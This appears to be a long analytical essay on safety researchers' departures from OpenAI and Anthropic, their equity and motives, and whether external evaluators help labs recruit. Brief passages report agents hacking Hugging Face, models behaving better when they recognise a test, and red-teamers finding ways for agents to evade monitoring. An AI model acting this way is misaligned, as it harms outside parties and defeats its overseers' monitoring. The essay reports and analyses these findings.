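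Lock-ups do little to keep people in their jobs, though, because someone who resigns still owns their vested shares and can sell them on the same dates. Vesting gives people a stronger reason to stay. On the day of the listing, none of the 1.03 billion restricted stock units had met its service condition. They were worth $85 billion at the listing price, an average of about $16 million per employee. Over four years, that is around $4 million a year on top of salary, twice Meta's reported starting offer. The typical employee has less than the average, but many recent hires would still lose a lot by leaving.

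For an early employee who already has $88 million, another $10 million in shares next year adds only about 0.11 under the logarithmic rule. They would leave for a job, perhaps at a non-profit evaluator, that they valued at 0.2 more than their present one apart from pay. A $10 million offer from Meta would also add only 0.11, so if senior alignment researchers leave Anthropic in 2027, pay elsewhere is unlikely to be the reason. They might have lost trust in the company, or they might just be able to afford to do what they had wanted to do for years.

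The listing should make new recruits' choices easier to interpret. Anyone can now look up what an Anthropic share is worth and compare an offer directly with a rival's. The shares also have less room to rise. Dina reports that the five analysts who rated the stock a buy had an average target of about $116, 31% above the price on 20 November. Another tenfold rise from $1.35 trillion would make Anthropic worth more than twice as much as Apple. An alignment researcher who joins in 2027 for less than another lab offers will probably be knowingly giving up real money.

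### People who plan to give it away

Some of this wealth will go to causes that its owners care about. Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to donate 80% of their equity. They each hold about 240 million shares, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (2026), so the seven pledges are worth about $110 billion at the listing price. Amodei wrote in a January 2026 essay that other employees had pledged shares worth billions of dollars and that the company would match their gifts. He didn't say how many people had pledged or what work they do, and some may not keep their pledges.

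An alignment researcher who means to give money away can use high pay to fund alignment work. Half of an $88 million stake would cover a $200,000 research salary for 220 years, much longer than one person's career. A researcher with this plan might take the best-paid offer out of concern about AI risk, though the decision would look like greed to others.

A donor should also have found Meta's $100 million more tempting than most people did. One who refused it either thought working for Meta would do harm that donations couldn't make up for, or expected Anthropic's shares to be worth more. Donation matching strengthens the second reason. If Anthropic matches gifts one for one, but only for people who stay until their shares vest, a researcher who gives away half of the $88 million directs $88 million to charity and keeps $44 million, a total of $132 million, which is more than Meta offered.

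## Why have safety researchers left OpenAI and Anthropic, and where did they go?

Nearly half of the safety researchers who have publicly left OpenAI by choice went to Anthropic. The rest went to non-profits, start-ups or independent work, or announced no new job. Far fewer have publicly left Anthropic, and one of them joined OpenAI. Nobody gave pay as a reason, and most of those who said they distrusted their employer did not join another frontier lab.

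The table lists 20 moves by 19 people between January 2021 and October 2026, with the reason each person gave publicly. Several are safety researchers only in the broad sense, because they worked on policy or governance rather than alignment.

| Person and role | Left | Went to | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano, led language-model alignment | OpenAI, January 2021 | Alignment Research Center, a non-profit he founded | More theoretical work |
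| Daniel Kokotajlo, governance researcher | OpenAI, April 2024 | AI Futures Project, a non-profit he founded | Lost confidence in OpenAI |
| Ilya Sutskever, co-head of superalignment | OpenAI, May 2024 | Safe Superintelligence, a start-up he co-founded | A personally meaningful project |
| Jan Leike, co-head of superalignment | OpenAI, May 2024 | Anthropic | Safety came second to products |
| Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Todor Markov, Jonathan Uesato and Jeffrey Wu, safety researchers | OpenAI, by August 2024 | Anthropic | Little or nothing at the time |
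| John Schulman, co-founder working on alignment | OpenAI, August 2024 | Anthropic | More alignment and hands-on work |
| Miles Brundage, senior policy adviser | OpenAI, October 2024 | A non-profit he founded | Independence and freedom to publish |
| Lilian Weng, head of safety systems | OpenAI, November 2024 | Thinking Machines Lab | A change after seven years |
| Richard Ngo, governance researcher | OpenAI, November 2024 | Independent research | Harder to trust that his work would do good |
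| Steven Adler, safety researcher | OpenAI, November 2024 | Independent writing | Fear about the pace of AI |
| John Schulman | Anthropic, February 2025 | Thinking Machines Lab | A compelling opportunity |
| Andrea Vallone, head of model policy | OpenAI, end of 2025 | Anthropic | To continue work on model behaviour |
| Dylan Scandinaro, safety staff | Anthropic, February 2026 | OpenAI | Urgent work on extreme risks |
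| Mrinank Sharma, head of Safeguards Research | Anthropic, February 2026 | No new employer | Pressure to set values aside |
| Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems | OpenAI, July 2026 | None announced | None reported |
| David Robinson, oversaw safety reports | OpenAI, by October 2026 | None announced | OpenAI is not careful enough |

The table covers people whose departures drew attention, so it is not a random sample of leavers. It also leaves out dismissals and people, such as Jacob Coxon, who left over safety but worked on something else.

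### How Anthropic began

The table leaves out the most important move because many of the people who made it did not work on safety. Around the end of 2020, Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left with several colleagues to found Anthropic. They included Daniela Amodei, who ran safety and policy, and Chris Olah, who led interpretability research. Dario Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision, and better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own. Benjamin Mann said more bluntly that safety wasn't the top priority at OpenAI. Both men have recruited for Anthropic ever since, and the story of its founding helps them do so.

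Anthropic's safety reputation cannot have attracted its founders, because the company did not exist yet and its reputation came from them. They had doubts about their employer, OpenAI, and wanted to keep working with certain colleagues, two motives that usually occur together.

Christiano left OpenAI within weeks of Anthropic's founders, but he started a non-profit because he wanted to work on theory. He had worked with Amodei and Leike on a 2017 paper behind the now standard method of training models on human judgments, so he would have been an obvious recruit for Anthropic if friendship decided these moves.

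### The break-up of the superalignment team

OpenAI set up its superalignment team in July 2023 and gave it four years to work out how to control AI much more capable than people. The team's two leaders resigned within hours of each other in May 2024. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its priorities for quite some time (Fortune, 2024). He also wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power. Within two weeks he had joined Anthropic, where he said he would continue the same mission.

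Of the moves in the table, Leike's best fits the idea that safety reputation decides where alignment researchers work. He gave OpenAI's attitude to safety as his reason for leaving, then joined Anthropic, the lab with the strongest reputation for safety. But his team at OpenAI was also short of computing power, and Anthropic wanted him to lead similar research. A researcher who only wanted to get experiments done might have made the same choice.

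In a friendly farewell, Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build highly capable AI safely. Six months earlier he had joined the board's vote to remove Sam Altman, so the farewell may not reflect what he thought.

By that August, at least eight more people who worked on the safety of highly capable AI had left OpenAI, according to a list in Fortune. At least six joined Anthropic: Burns, Kirchner, Markov, Schulman, Uesato and Wu. The table omits the other two, Steven Bills and Yuri Burda, because their next jobs are harder to establish. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former researcher who estimated that nearly half of OpenAI's staff in this area had left, also described these exits to Fortune. He had quit in protest that April, so he may have been inclined to see other people's departures as protests too.

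John Schulman's move from OpenAI to Anthropic shows the risk of inferring a researcher's motive from the move alone. He wrote that he wanted to concentrate on alignment and return to hands-on technical work. He added that he wasn't leaving because OpenAI lacked support for alignment research, and that its leaders had been committed to it. He had reasons to be polite, as a departing co-founder whose OpenAI shares were presumably worth a great deal. Still, his statement is the only direct evidence of his motive, and it contradicts the obvious explanation that he left because OpenAI neglected alignment.

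He stayed at Anthropic for about six months. In February 2025 he said he had enjoyed the research and the people there but had found another opportunity extremely compelling. He became chief scientist of Thinking Machines Lab, Mira Murati's start-up. It was not primarily a safety company, so a wish to do more alignment work does not explain the second move. Murati and several others there were his former colleagues from OpenAI.

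### What Kokotajlo was ready to lose

Kokotajlo's departure from OpenAI is a rare case in which the amount of money at stake is public. He left because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as AI approached human ability. He refused to sign the non-disparagement agreement that OpenAI then required of departing employees, and so risked losing his vested equity. He told The New York Times that the equity was worth about $1.7 million, and said elsewhere that it made up at least 85% of his family's wealth.

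On those figures, the family had about $2 million and stood to keep $300,000. Under the logarithmic rule used in earlier sections, the loss is ln(2.0) − ln(0.3), or about 1.9, more than nine times the 0.2 assigned to working at a trusted lab. If he expected to save another $1 million from later jobs, the loss falls to ln(3.0) − ln(1.3), or about 0.84. He may also have doubted that OpenAI would carry out the threat. At even odds, the expected loss would be about 0.42, still twice the 0.2 for working at a trusted lab.

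He kept the money because OpenAI dropped the term the following month. His willingness to lose it is good evidence that some people in this field care a great deal about doing what they think is right.

Kokotajlo risked the $1.7 million for the freedom to speak. He was leaving whether or not he signed OpenAI's exit papers, so the sum does not measure what he would have given up to work at one lab over another. Other people signed the same papers and said so once OpenAI released them from their promises not to criticize it. Kokotajlo was also a governance researcher, and his is a single case that became famous because few people would have done the same.

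### Later departures from OpenAI

Miles Brundage advised OpenAI on whether the company and the world were ready for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at nearly any intellectual task. He led a team that worked on policies to prepare for AGI (Meyer, 2024, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*). OpenAI disbanded the team when he left in October 2024, and The Obsolete Newsletter saw this as a further move away from the company's original mission. Brundage said he wanted to publish more freely than OpenAI allowed and to be a less biased voice in public debate. He later founded a non-profit that promotes outside audits of AI companies.

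Richard Ngo, who had also worked on governance, left the next month. He wrote that he had found it harder to trust that his work at OpenAI would benefit the world in the long run. Steven Adler left around the same time and said in January 2025 that the pace of AI development terrified him. He worried about all the labs racing each other, so moving to a rival would not have addressed his concern.

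Johannes Heidecke, who succeeded Weng as head of safety systems, had joined OpenAI as a safety analyst in 2021. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that he left in July 2026, while OpenAI was merging its safety and research teams under one vice-president, its second such reorganisation in less than two years. The article is inconsistent about whether he left before or after the merger. He may have left because he had lost authority in the merger, or OpenAI may have merged the teams to fill the gap after he resigned.

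David Robinson explained his departure in more detail than most. He spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he helped write its rules for handling dangerous model abilities and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major model launches, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). In an essay for The Atlantic that October, he objected to OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems appear, and said he wanted precautions closer to those of nuclear power and aviation. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

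Robinson made a specific complaint about something his job let him observe. He also had less to lose by speaking out than Kokotajlo would have had, because OpenAI could no longer threaten to take away vested shares. His essay criticised AI companies in general as well as OpenAI, and he did not announce a move to a company he considered safer.

### Moves out of Anthropic

The best-documented move from Anthropic's safety staff to a rival is Dylan Scandinaro's. In February 2026 he became OpenAI's head of preparedness, in charge of testing models for catastrophic abilities. OpenAI had advertised the job at $555,000 a year plus equity. In his announcement he thanked Anthropic and wrote that little time was left to deal with risks of extreme and even irrecoverable harm.

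A researcher who believed that and chose by reputation would probably have stayed at Anthropic. Scandinaro may have thought, as Halberstadt argues about alignment jobs generally, that a worried person does more good at a lab with more to fix. The new job was also very senior. Money is a less likely explanation than it seems, because he gave up any unvested Anthropic shares in the month the company's valuation doubled. However, the terms OpenAI gave him are not public.

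No similarly prominent safety researcher seems to have moved from Anthropic to Google DeepMind or Meta.

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, left in the same month as Scandinaro. According to the web article *The Safety Exodus*, he posted a two-page letter saying that the world was in peril from several connected crises, including AI. Intelligibberish's *The People Building AI Keep Quitting and Warning Us* (2026) quotes him as writing that people at Anthropic "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most", and that he had seen this in himself and in society too. He gave no example of a decision he thought wrong, and his plans included studying poetry. His departure is hard to read as distrust of Anthropic in particular, and he wasn't looking for a safer lab.

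Jacob Coxon's resignation that September was much more famous, but he was a pretraining researcher. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that he had been at Anthropic for only four months, after a longer spell at OpenAI, so he was one of the many people who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. He accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence, but he told Mills he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors. He feared that it would have to later.

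Mills's headline about giving up his equity is true but easy to overrate. None of his Anthropic shares would vest until he had worked there for six months. If his grant was worth $4 million over four years, staying two more months would have brought him an eighth of it, or $500,000, which would be worth about $750,000 at the listing price. The rest was pay for work he hadn't done. He also kept his OpenAI equity. He gave up a large income but, unlike Kokotajlo, did not risk most of what he already owned.

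The reaction inside Anthropic to Coxon's departure is more informative about alignment researchers than the departure itself. Evan Hubinger, who still leads alignment science there, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that two current employees publicly agreed with Coxon. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. People with nearly the same view of the danger therefore made opposite decisions about whether to stay, so something other than how worried they were must have separated them. One possible difference is whether they think staying helps, which the field is split on.

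### People OpenAI dismissed

Dismissals reflect an employer's decisions and are only indirect evidence of what researchers want. On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. They were Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* (2026). OpenAI accused them of mishandling sensitive information, and the Journal reported that they had allegedly shared some with an outside AI safety organisation. The company has not identified the information or the organisation, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). The three accused OpenAI of putting corporate interests ahead of safety, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

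Each side has a strong interest in its own version, and an outsider can't judge between them without the documents. Korbak and Balesni were alignment researchers who had come to OpenAI from outside. In 2025, when Korbak worked at the UK AI Security Institute and Balesni at the evaluator Apollo Research, they led a widely read paper on monitoring how models reason. OpenAI's reputation evidently didn't deter them from joining.

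OpenAI had also dismissed two members of the superalignment team in April 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, again over alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner said the document was harmless and that he had angered managers by raising security concerns. Counting these five people among the resignations would exaggerate how much OpenAI's losses reflect researchers' views of its safety record. The dismissals may still have changed how other researchers see the company, and any resignations that result would belong in the count.

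### Where they went, and the work they did

| Destination | From OpenAI | From Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Rival frontier lab | 8 | 1 |
| Non-profit | 3 | 0 |
| Start-up | 2 | 1 |
| Independent work, or nothing announced | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 17 | 3 |

All eight people who left OpenAI for a rival lab chose Anthropic, while one person moved from Anthropic to OpenAI. This eight-to-one ratio matches the one SignalFire found among engineers, and it needs the same correction for the labs' sizes. Suppose OpenAI has twice as many safety staff as Anthropic, which is roughly in line with Olson's count. If safety staff at both labs were equally likely to switch, two-thirds of the moves between them would be expected to start at OpenAI, and at least eight of nine would do so about 14% of the time by chance. The preference for Anthropic is probably real, given everything else known, but nine moves are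 too few to establish it.

The type of work people did explains much of where they went. Of the nine who plainly did alignment research at OpenAI (Christiano, Sutskever, Leike, Schulman and the five from Fortune's list), seven went to Anthropic. None of the five who worked mainly on governance, policy or general safety questions (Kokotajlo, Brundage, Ngo, Adler and Robinson) announced a move to another lab. They could keep thinking and writing about AI anywhere. Most alignment researchers need access to large models and a lot of computing power, which only a few companies could offer in 2024. Anyone leaving OpenAI who wanted to continue the same experiments therefore had few possible employers, whatever they thought of each one's principles.

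Google DeepMind also had a sizeable alignment team, so Anthropic was not the only name on that list. If the seven had decided separately, and each had been equally likely to choose either company, there would have been only a 1 in 128 chance that all of them chose Anthropic.

### Distrust

Only four people in the 20 moves, Kokotajlo, Leike, Ngo and Robinson, clearly said in public that they had lost trust in their employer. All four were leaving OpenAI. Sharma and Adler expressed wider worries. In eight other moves, people cited the work, their independence or their own lives, and in the remaining six they said little or nothing when they left.

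Of the four who voiced distrust, only Leike went to another lab. Seven of the eight people who went from OpenAI to Anthropic made no such complaint at the time. It seems that distrust of one lab often grows into doubt about all of them, while those who still want to work at a lab leave quietly. If most leavers were looking for a lab they could trust, we would expect the opposite pattern.

Researchers who leave quietly may still distrust the company. Todor Markov said little when he left OpenAI in 2024, but in 2025 he gave a statement in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, accusing Altman of misleading staff about the exit agreements. His testimony isn't neutral, since by then he worked for a competitor and was supporting the lawsuit, but it does show that the count of four is too low. It is unclear how many of the others who left quietly felt the same way.

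Nicholas Carlini, a safety researcher who studies how to attack and defend AI models, left Google DeepMind for Anthropic in 2025. He wrote that he disagreed with DeepMind's leadership about publishing that kind of research, and that people at Anthropic cared about the problems he cared about. He chose Anthropic partly for its attitude to safety, but being able to publish there was also a benefit to him as a scientist.

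### Friends and shares

Leike joined Anthropic in May 2024, and several of his former colleagues followed within months. Andrea Vallone, who had led OpenAI's research on how ChatGPT should respond to people in distress, joined his team in January 2026. She said she was keen to continue studying how to shape a model's behaviour. If the people who moved in 2024 in effect made one joint decision, the odds of 1 in 128 become something like 1 in 2, and the flow to Anthropic reflects the preferences of Leike and a few others.

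Yet Schulman left Anthropic for Thinking Machines after six months, and the other five who had come from OpenAI around the same time are not reported to have followed him. They had some reason to stay besides working with him. It might have been trust in Anthropic, but the alignment work, Leike's leadership and unvested shares would also have encouraged them to stay.

Pay may have mattered even though nobody mentioned it. In the first half of 2024, investors valued Anthropic at about $18 billion and OpenAI at about $86 billion. When Anthropic listed in November 2026, its valuation was more than 80 times as high. Someone who received $1 million of Anthropic shares in mid-2024 and stayed until they vested would have held about $40 million at the listing, even if new shares had halved their percentage of the company. People who left OpenAI after May 2024 could normally keep their vested shares,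 so moving to Anthropic usually gave them stakes in both companies.

Nobody could have counted on a rise like that, and in 2024 OpenAI was the more obvious way to get rich, so the researchers who moved to Anthropic were probably not chasing money. But they didn't have to sacrifice much either, since Anthropic could already pay well, and in hindsight the move was one of the best-paid in the industry. The people who clearly accepted less went to non-profits or into independent work. None of the 20 moves involved an alignment researcher taking a publicly known pay cut to join a safer frontier lab, which would be the clearest way to separate the effect of reputation from that of pay.

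### Who speaks in public

Outsiders learn about these decisions mostly from people who choose to explain them, and those who leave in protest have the most reason to do so. Suppose 100 safety researchers leave the labs, 30 of them out of distrust. If half of those 30 explain themselves in public and a tenth of the other 70 do, 15 of the 22 public statements, or 68%, will be about distrust, more than twice its real share.

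Some researchers' moves have drawn far more public attention than others. Coxon's thread had 169 million views within five days, 28 times as many as Leike's resignation drew in 2024, according to the blogger paddo (2026) in *I Agree With Jacob*. That puts Leike's at about 6 million, although he ran one of the best-known alignment teams and Coxon was a 27-year-old who worked on pretraining. Scandinaro's move in the opposite direction drew far less notice than either.

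Press accounts of an exodus also tend to combine unlike cases. In February 2026, Sharma's letter appeared in the same week that Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, resigned, objecting to advertising in ChatGPT. She argued in The New York Times that the ads would give the company strong incentives to break its own rules (Tech Brew, 2026). Two co-founders of xAI also left that week with amicable farewells, and Musk implied that he had decided they should go. Intelligibberish described Hitzig, Sharma and xAI's departing founders as part of one pattern of people quitting over safety. Only Sharma ran a safety team, and the xAI founders had not given safety as their reason.

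OpenAI's old exit terms kept some critics quiet, so protests from before May 2024 are probably under-represented. People who hope to work at another lab also have reason to be polite about the last one. Weng's farewell said she wanted to explore something new after seven years, which a contented person or an unhappy but careful one could have written.

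## Does external testing help a lab hire and keep alignment researchers?

Hardly any direct evidence shows that external testing decides where alignment researchers work. None of the 19 people in the table of departures said that outside testing had drawn them to a lab. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who has an interest in the answer, makes the main argument that it could. Labs gave outside testers much deeper access in the autumn of 2026, too recently to affect any published figures on hiring or retention.

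### Amodei's account

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay published on 30 November, describes how a careful lab can improve its rivals:

1. The lab adopts a responsible practice that outsiders can see, which he calls X.
2. Candidates choose that lab because of X.
3. Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason.
4. Once a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in X.

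He calls this a "race to the top" and writes that the last step follows "almost without fail". He had already described the routine at a conference in 2024. *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* (Fore, 2026) quotes him saying he asks new hires to send the competitor a written list of reasons. He said that after about five lists, the competitor "gets really sick of it" and soon has a team doing the same thing.

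Amodei writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates and that "many" joined because of some practice, but he doesn't say how many, in which jobs or because of which practices. Outside testing of models may be one of the practices he has in mind, and alignment researchers are presumably among the recruits, but he mentions neither in that passage.

He also hears these reasons from people who have just accepted a job from him and know which answer he would like, and he then asks them to repeat their reasons to a rival. Someone who joined for the shares can give those reasons as easily as someone who joined for the safety practices, so the rival learns little about how many candidates cared about safety.

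If a rival lab lost 100 candidates to Anthropic in a year and five of them wrote to say that outside testing was the reason, those five could, on Amodei's account, be enough to make the rival adopt it too. The other 95 may have chosen Anthropic for its pay, its models or their friends there. The race to the top could therefore change how labs behave even if safety reputation decides only a few people's choices.

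Once every lab has adopted a safety practice, that practice no longer gives candidates a reason to prefer one lab, and they go back to comparing pay, colleagues and computing power. A lab that wants to keep recruiting on its safety record needs practices that its rivals are unwilling to copy.

### Did recruits cause the copying?

Amodei's favourite example of copying is Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, a set of promises to tighten safeguards as models become more dangerous. In March 2025 he said the other companies had all followed within a few months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations transcript *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023. OpenAI published a similar one three months later, but Google DeepMind took eight months and Meta about 17. By then governments had pressed the companies for such policies at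 summits in Britain and South Korea, so job candidates' complaints were at most one cause among several.

OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise of embedded evaluators much faster. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei promised outside evaluators ongoing access to Anthropic similar to an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Sam Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI on 12 September, at most 12 days later, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). In that time, hardly any candidate could have turned OpenAI down over a practice that Anthropic had promised but not yet started.

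Altman had other reasons to act. That summer hundreds of OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) puts his promise in the context of that attack and the public alarm that followed. Later in September, AI companies signed an accord with the White House pledging to work with outside auditors or evaluators. In this case the rival seems to have copied because of publicity and politics, and less, if at all, because of recruitment.

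### What outsiders can see at each lab

Until recently, outsiders mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model can also do damage inside the company before release, and it may behave better than usual if it recognises a test. Apollo sells external testing, so it benefits when labs buy more of it, but alignment researchers know the weaknesses of pre-release tests well and are unlikely to admire a lab much for testing they consider superficial.

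External testers gained more access to labs' models in 2026. From February, METR ran a pilot on the risks of AI agents used inside companies. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part and let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited written reasoning.

On 15 October Anthropic went further and gave a METR team what it calls employee-like access. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can require them to remove some sensitive information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that SecureBio and Accenture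 also evaluate its work.

OpenAI followed a month later with four assessors. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. Their access is narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the arrangement isn't comparable to employee-like access. Transluce's staff have six weeks, OpenAI decides whether to grant each further request, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, can publish which requests OpenAI refused, and will send its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

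Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. They can publish what they learn from talking to employees only if OpenAI confirms it or they can establish it independently.

The table sets these arrangements beside the retention and hiring figures discussed earlier. Google and Meta may also have arrangements that they haven't publicised.

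| Lab | Still there after two years (SignalFire) | Arrivals per departure (Zeki) | Outside access announced in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) | Six METR staff with employee-like access, plus other evaluators |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) | METR's pilot |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) | METR's pilot, then four assessors with narrower access |
| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) | METR's pilot |

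Anthropic leads in every column, and the order of the other labs depends on the measure. SignalFire ranks DeepMind above OpenAI on staff retention, but DeepMind has announced less outside access than OpenAI, so SignalFire's ranking doesn't match the ranking by access. Zeki's ranking does match, though growth distorts the ratio it uses.

Even a perfect match would prove very little. With four labs, one would turn up by chance once in 24 times, and any lab that is good at safety in general would probably do well in both columns. The dates are a bigger problem, because SignalFire's figures describe people who joined more than three years before METR's staff moved into Anthropic's offices, and embedded evaluators can't have kept anyone there in 2024.

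### When testing is a believable sign

Almost any lab will claim to take safety seriously, so the claim alone is weak evidence that it does. Economists call an action a costly signal of a quality when a company without that quality would find the action too expensive to imitate. The action has to be more expensive for a careless company than for a careful one, because otherwise a rich but careless company could pay for it too.

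External testing can help researchers identify careful labs if careless labs would lose by inviting testers. Suppose the invitation is worth $200 million to a lab through easier hiring and a better reputation, and a damaging published finding would cost it $400 million. A careful lab with a 25% chance of such a finding would lose $100 million on average from testing, so it still gains by inviting testers. A careless lab with a 75% chance would lose $300 million on average, which is more than the invitation is worth.

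Now suppose both labs can remove enough from the testers' reports to halve the damage. The average cost falls to $50 million for the careful lab and $150 million for the careless one. Both gain by inviting testers, so researchers can no longer tell from the invitation which lab is careful. The terms of access therefore matter more than the number of evaluators a lab announces.

People in the field pay attention to the terms of external testing. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that OpenAI's assessors had very narrow access, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry, welcomed the programme and its choice of assessors but wrote that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers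 found the conditions unacceptable. An OpenAI spokesperson told NPR that no standards exist yet for this work and that the company expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

These critics are few and unusually attentive, but so are alignment researchers. If the critics resemble the people OpenAI most wants to hire, the pledge may have helped OpenAI less than the announcement suggested, and the gap between the pledge and the programme may even have lost it some trust.

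Amodei defends Anthropic's record by pointing to decisions that cost it money. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports that these include holding back its Mythos model for four months and refusing to sell to firms under Chinese control. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, adds others from Amodei's list, such as the company's clash with the Pentagon and a gift of 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. He accepts that the costs were substantial but thinks other considerations forced several of the decisions. Amodei concedes that a critic could suggest an ulterior motive for each decision.

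Outside testing is in one respect a better signal of a company's care than any of these. A careless company risks more than a careful one by admitting evaluators who can publish, because there is more for them to find, whereas giving away stock costs both the same.

Even good testers can't certify that a lab is safe, though. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. An evaluator's reassuring conclusion is therefore partly a judgment, and researchers who could make that judgment themselves will want to see the evidence.

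### Critical reviews

Testing can also damage a lab's reputation, as Anthropic found in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR assessed Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

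This criticism could matter a lot to alignment researchers, since many of them would be joining Anthropic to work on its alignment training. Anthropic had the right to veto the review, which METR agreed to before the new terms of 15 October, but Jurkovic and colleagues state that Anthropic removed nothing. A researcher could reasonably lose some confidence in the safeguards and still think the company more honest for letting the criticism be published.

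A rough calculation shows how these two effects combine. Suppose a researcher thinks a lab is equally likely to be careful or careless, and that 80% of careful labs and 30% of careless ones would admit outside reviewers. If the lab admits them, the researcher's confidence that it is careful rises from 50% to 73%. Suppose the reviewers then publish something critical, which they would do for 40% of careful labs and 70% of careless ones. The researcher's confidence falls to 60%, which is still higher than at the start and far above the 22% it would be if the lab had admitted nobody.

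That result depends on testing being voluntary. If a law or an accord requires every lab to admit reviewers, a researcher learns nothing about a lab from the fact that it admits them, and the same critical review would cut the researcher's confidence from 50% to 36%. Inviting testers may therefore help less with recruiting as testing becomes normal, and researchers may judge labs on the findings instead.

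METR later agreed, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could share its main conclusions freely. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but without that evidence, readers have to take METR's word for the conclusions.

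The findings at the two labs are fairly similar. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its agents and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR. A similar exercise at OpenAI found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. When the exercise began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement-learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error, but it now monitors every run for its most capable models. Labs that don't allow such tests have no findings like these, but that doesn't make them safer.

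Reviews can also change what a lab does. After reviewing an earlier Anthropic report on automated research, METR (2026) expected the company to revise the public version to match points in METR's updated review. An alignment researcher who sees outside criticism lead to changes has a reason to think internal criticism would too.

### Moves after a lab changed course

Joe Benton, the researcher who has most clearly connected a job move with outside testing, left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join METR, an outside evaluator. He explains why in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026). He believes competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety. He does not single out Anthropic, though he thinks it has avoided an incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack partly by luck.

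Benton's move suggests a drawback of external testing that Amodei's account leaves out. Evaluators need the same few senior people as the labs, and each new testing programme creates more of these jobs. A lab might improve its reputation among researchers by letting METR test its models and still lose one of its staff to METR. Anthropic also says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate, which complicates the move for anyone with a large stake.

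Changes to labs' safety policies give a rough test of whether researchers respond to them. In 2026 Anthropic revised its responsible scaling policy. According to Mowshowitz, Nathan Calvin, a critic who scrutinises AI companies professionally, wrote that the company had abandoned its promise to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not show that the risks were under control. Amodei defended the revision as necessary for flexibility. If safety reputation decided where alignment researchers work, some of Anthropic's should have left.

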